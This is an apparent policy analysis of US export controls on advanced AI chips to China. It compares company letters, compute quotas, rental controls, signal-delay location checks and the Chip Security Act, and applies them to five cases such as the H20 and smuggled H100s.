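Congress is considering a rough substitute for an index. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). At the recent rate of progress, the best chips will have about twice today's 16-bit performance by the end of that period. Nvidia could then argue that Blackwell is old enough to sell, as it argued about the H200.

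### Letters to individual companies

The quickest way for officials to block exports of a redesigned chip is to send its maker a letter saying the chip now needs a licence. If they had done this when the A800 appeared in November 2022, they would not have had to wait a year for new thresholds. They can also send letters to other suppliers, and reportedly used one in November 2024 to make TSMC stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

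A letter binds only the company that receives it, so buyers can turn to a competitor until the competitor receives one too. A letter deters a redesign only if the manufacturer expects it to come soon after sales begin. Nvidia earned roughly $1 billion a month from the H20 in 2024, so a letter in the first month of sales would have made the chip a poor investment. Nvidia received the letter after 14 months of sales.

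Letters are expensive for companies that followed the published rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 letter, and customers in other countries could see that a legal order might become illegal overnight. Officials can withdraw a letter as easily as they send it, and the Trump administration did so within three months. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). That would make a reversal harder, but Congress can't review a new chip in a week.

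### Limits on total quantity

A quota limits the total computing power that a country can buy, regardless of which chips provide it. Manufacturers would have little reason to make a weaker chip, because halving a chip's performance would let them sell twice as many chips but no more computing power in total. A quota for China would have limited sales of the A800 and H20, and quotas for Malaysia and Singapore would have reduced the supply of chips available to smuggle or rent.

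The unit of a quota still affects which chips countries buy. The Diffusion Rule gave most countries 790 million TPP, enough for about 50,000 H100s. If H20s had counted towards that quota, a country could have bought about 334,000 of them, with eight times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s. A quota in TPP would therefore push buyers towards chips suited to running models. A fairer unit would combine processing performance and memory bandwidth, but officials would have to decide how much weight to give each.

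Quotas are hard on third countries. Honest companies compete with each other and with smugglers for the same allowance, and large buyers can use it up early. Governments also have to explain to their voters why the United States decides how many data centres the country may have.

### Renting instead of selling

Another option is to refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies but let them rent chips from operators the United States trusts. A ban on sales does not affect chips already delivered, such as DeepSeek's H800s. If DeepSeek had rented those chips instead, the operator could have switched them off on the day of the ban, though DeepSeek would have kept any model it had already trained and copied.

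Operators could watch for such training. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the network traffic for billing. In tests, software that used this kind of data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Even if no one disguised their work, the software would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 customers are training models and the software misclassifies 5% of each group, it will correctly flag 19 customers and wrongly flag 49.

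Ansari warns that a customer turned away by one company can also split the work among several others. The November 2026 rule makes this possible because its limit of 12 million TPP applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, and not to each customer. A limit per customer would address the problem better, but competing companies would have to share records about their clients. Most of that burden would fall on foreign operators, and some of their customers would prefer a supplier that asks for less information.

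### Checking where a chip is

None of these designs does much about a chip that someone has already smuggled. Export controls assume that someone can verify who has the chip after the sale, Ansari argues, but do not themselves provide a way to do it. Location verification would fill part of that gap. Satellite positioning is of little use inside a data centre, so the main proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

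1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to answer a server, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem farther away than it is if equipment is slow, but it cannot seem closer. A chip in Beijing, about 4,300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 43 milliseconds to answer a server there, so it could not pass for a chip in Malaysia.

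The method isn't precise enough to show which side of a border a nearby chip is on. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and a chip without a network connection can't respond at all. A chip may fail to respond because it was smuggled, because a cable broke or because it is in a secure facility, so someone has to follow up.

If chips had to verify their location, buyers would look for older chips without the feature, domestic chips or rented ones. A chip rented from a data centre in Malaysia would pass the location check because it really is there. For chips to check rentals too, they would have to count their own operations. Ansari cites estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop this counter and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

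### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025), covered chips under export classification 3A090 and predicted that detecting smuggling better would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. A later version, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), listed what would count as a security mechanism: inspections at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location checks based on signal delay, or other methods the Commerce Secretary approves.

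*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, says location checks would probably become the main method, although GeoComply sells location checks and would profit from that. The Commerce Department could instead choose inspections alone. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random, as in nuclear verification. An operator who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

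Random inspections could be small. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips but 500 are missing, and an inspector asks to see 60 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The bill's timeline has also lengthened. Rehman compared the May 2025 text with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and found that the deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year. More advanced mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after the law passes, and the Commerce Secretary would no longer have to require them.

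A criminal case helped the bill advance. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with the one-year deadline unchanged.

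On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Congress had not passed the bill by December 9, but The Business Times expected it to within days. If the bill passes then, its one-year deadline would require exported chips to have a security mechanism by about December 2027.

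### Objections to on-chip verification

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber (2025), argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a switch built into every chip would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that let the authorities decrypt communications. A researcher soon found a weakness in it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that American and allied governments would use the same chips. An attacker who broke the mechanism might locate or even disable sensitive computers.

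Supporters reply that a location check needs no switch. The chip returns a signed number, and the server estimates roughly how far away the chip is without receiving any information about the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says the check protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. This answers the objection to a plain location check fairly well, although any new software that communicates with the outside adds some risk. It does not answer the worry about later requirements, because the Senate bill also required officials to study ways of changing how diverted chips work.

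Open designs could reduce distrust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests security processors whose designs anyone can inspect. Two groups of countries that don't trust each other could each supply one processor, and the device would work only if both processors agreed. The proposal is for a future treaty and would take much longer to put in place than a software update.

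The Semiconductor Industry Association has also questioned whether tracking can work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is more believable because press reports in December 2025 had already described optional Nvidia software that could estimate which country a chip was in.

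A determined government could probably defeat the mechanism on some chips, so Ansari recommends aiming for tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with it, instead of hardware that nobody can break. This is enough for export controls if an operator who can't explain a damaged or unresponsive chip can't get more chips.

The commercial objection, that tracking will put off buyers, is harder to answer. Two months after lawmakers introduced the bill, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building tracking into the H20, and buyers elsewhere may also dislike chips that report to an American server. The Center for AI Safety argues that verification would help exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it could see where the chips went. BIS would then have to let a Malaysian company that accepts tracking, for example, get its chips without the long wait for a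 licence.

### Five cases

The table applies the main designs to five ways Chinese companies have obtained computing power. The chip test covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 gigabytes per second. The quota applies to every country, including China, and the user controls are those in force since November 2026.

| Case | Chip test with "or" | Letter to the maker | National quota | User and rental controls | Location check |
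|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Yes: TPP of 4,992 | Yes, once officials act | Partly: limits the number sold | No: chip below the 2022 thresholds | No: legally in China |
| H20 | Yes: memory bandwidth of 4,000 | Yes, but it took 14 months | Weakly, if the quota counts only TPP | No: chip below the 2023 thresholds | No: legally in China |
| Smuggled H100 | No: already restricted | No: already restricted | Partly: fewer chips to divert | Only if someone finds the real buyer | Probably, if someone follows up on silent chips |
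| Rented Blackwell cluster | No: stays outside China | No: nothing to redesign | Partly: fewer chips to rent | Yes, above 12 million TPP | No: where it should be |
| Huawei chip | No: not a US product | Only through its foundry | No: made in China | Only through its suppliers | No: Huawei would not install it |

The chip test, the rental control and the location check would together have caught four of the five cases. No rule about American chips covers the fifth, which is Huawei. The United States can only slow Huawei by restricting the dies, memory and machines that the company gets from abroad.

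### Advance notice and stockpiling

Even a well-designed rule loses much of its effect if buyers expect it. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped more than half of all the high-bandwidth memory that China bought in the last weeks before the December 2024 control applied. In November 2026, days before BIS published its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions.

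The government has sometimes shortened or removed the delay between announcing a control and applying it. It planned to give companies 30 days before the October 2023 thresholds took effect, but six days after announcing them, it told Nvidia that they applied to its data-centre chips immediately. The H20 letter of April 2025 also gave no grace period and stopped $2.5 billion of shipments in that quarter, or about 205,000 chips at $12,200 each.

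Companies need some notice to cancel orders and find other customers, and officials learn from their comments. BIS could give them that time without setting off a rush to buy chips before the rule takes effect by capping shipments during the notice period at the previous year's level. It would still have to keep its plans secret until the notice period began. Congress can't keep its plans secret, and chip buyers have known about the Chip Security Act, for example, since May 2025.

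### Staff and budget

BIS had a budget of about $200 million in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in that much every four hours. According to CNAS, one BIS officer was responsible for checking exports across Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. The November 2026 rule added licences for four countries in that region and a duty to find out who rents from their data centres.

How much a small staff limits enforcement depends on the control's design. BIS can compare a data sheet with a threshold in minutes, but someone may have to visit two buildings in Malaysia to find out whether they share workloads. The government had the same problem with supercomputers, with about 700 inspections outstanding in 2002.

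Informants could help enforce export controls. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would have BIS reward people who report illegal exports. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May. Informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). A fine of $8.5 million, the amount an IBM subsidiary paid in the 1990s, would produce a reward of between $850,000 and $2.55 million. Rewards work well against concealment, since several people in a smuggling network usually know what is going on, but they would not have affected sales of the H20, which was legal.

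More staff would not help either if political leaders choose not to use their powers. Reuters reports that lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist.

### Cooperation by allies

Allied countries make most of the machines and much of the memory that China needs for its own AI chips. The MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would push these countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes McGuire's assessment that negotiators softened the bill but kept a ban on using US technology in several critical tools that companies can still export to China.

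A ban of this kind works as long as foreign toolmakers need American parts. It also gives them a reason to stop using those parts, and suppliers to Dutch or Japanese toolmakers could develop replacements, as Europe's satellite industry did. An agreement that the Dutch and Japanese governments support would last longer. CoCom's members kept such an agreement going for more than 40 years. But an agreement takes more time to reach and probably covers fewer machines.

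Stopping smuggling and stopping renting require help from different countries. Singapore's prosecutors can search a warehouse in Singapore and Malaysia's customs officers can open a container, but BIS usually has to ask their governments. Both governments had begun to act in 2025, and both countries are now on the list of those with a higher risk of diversion. If BIS tied removal from that list to results, such as shared customs data or joint inspections, both governments would have more reason to continue.
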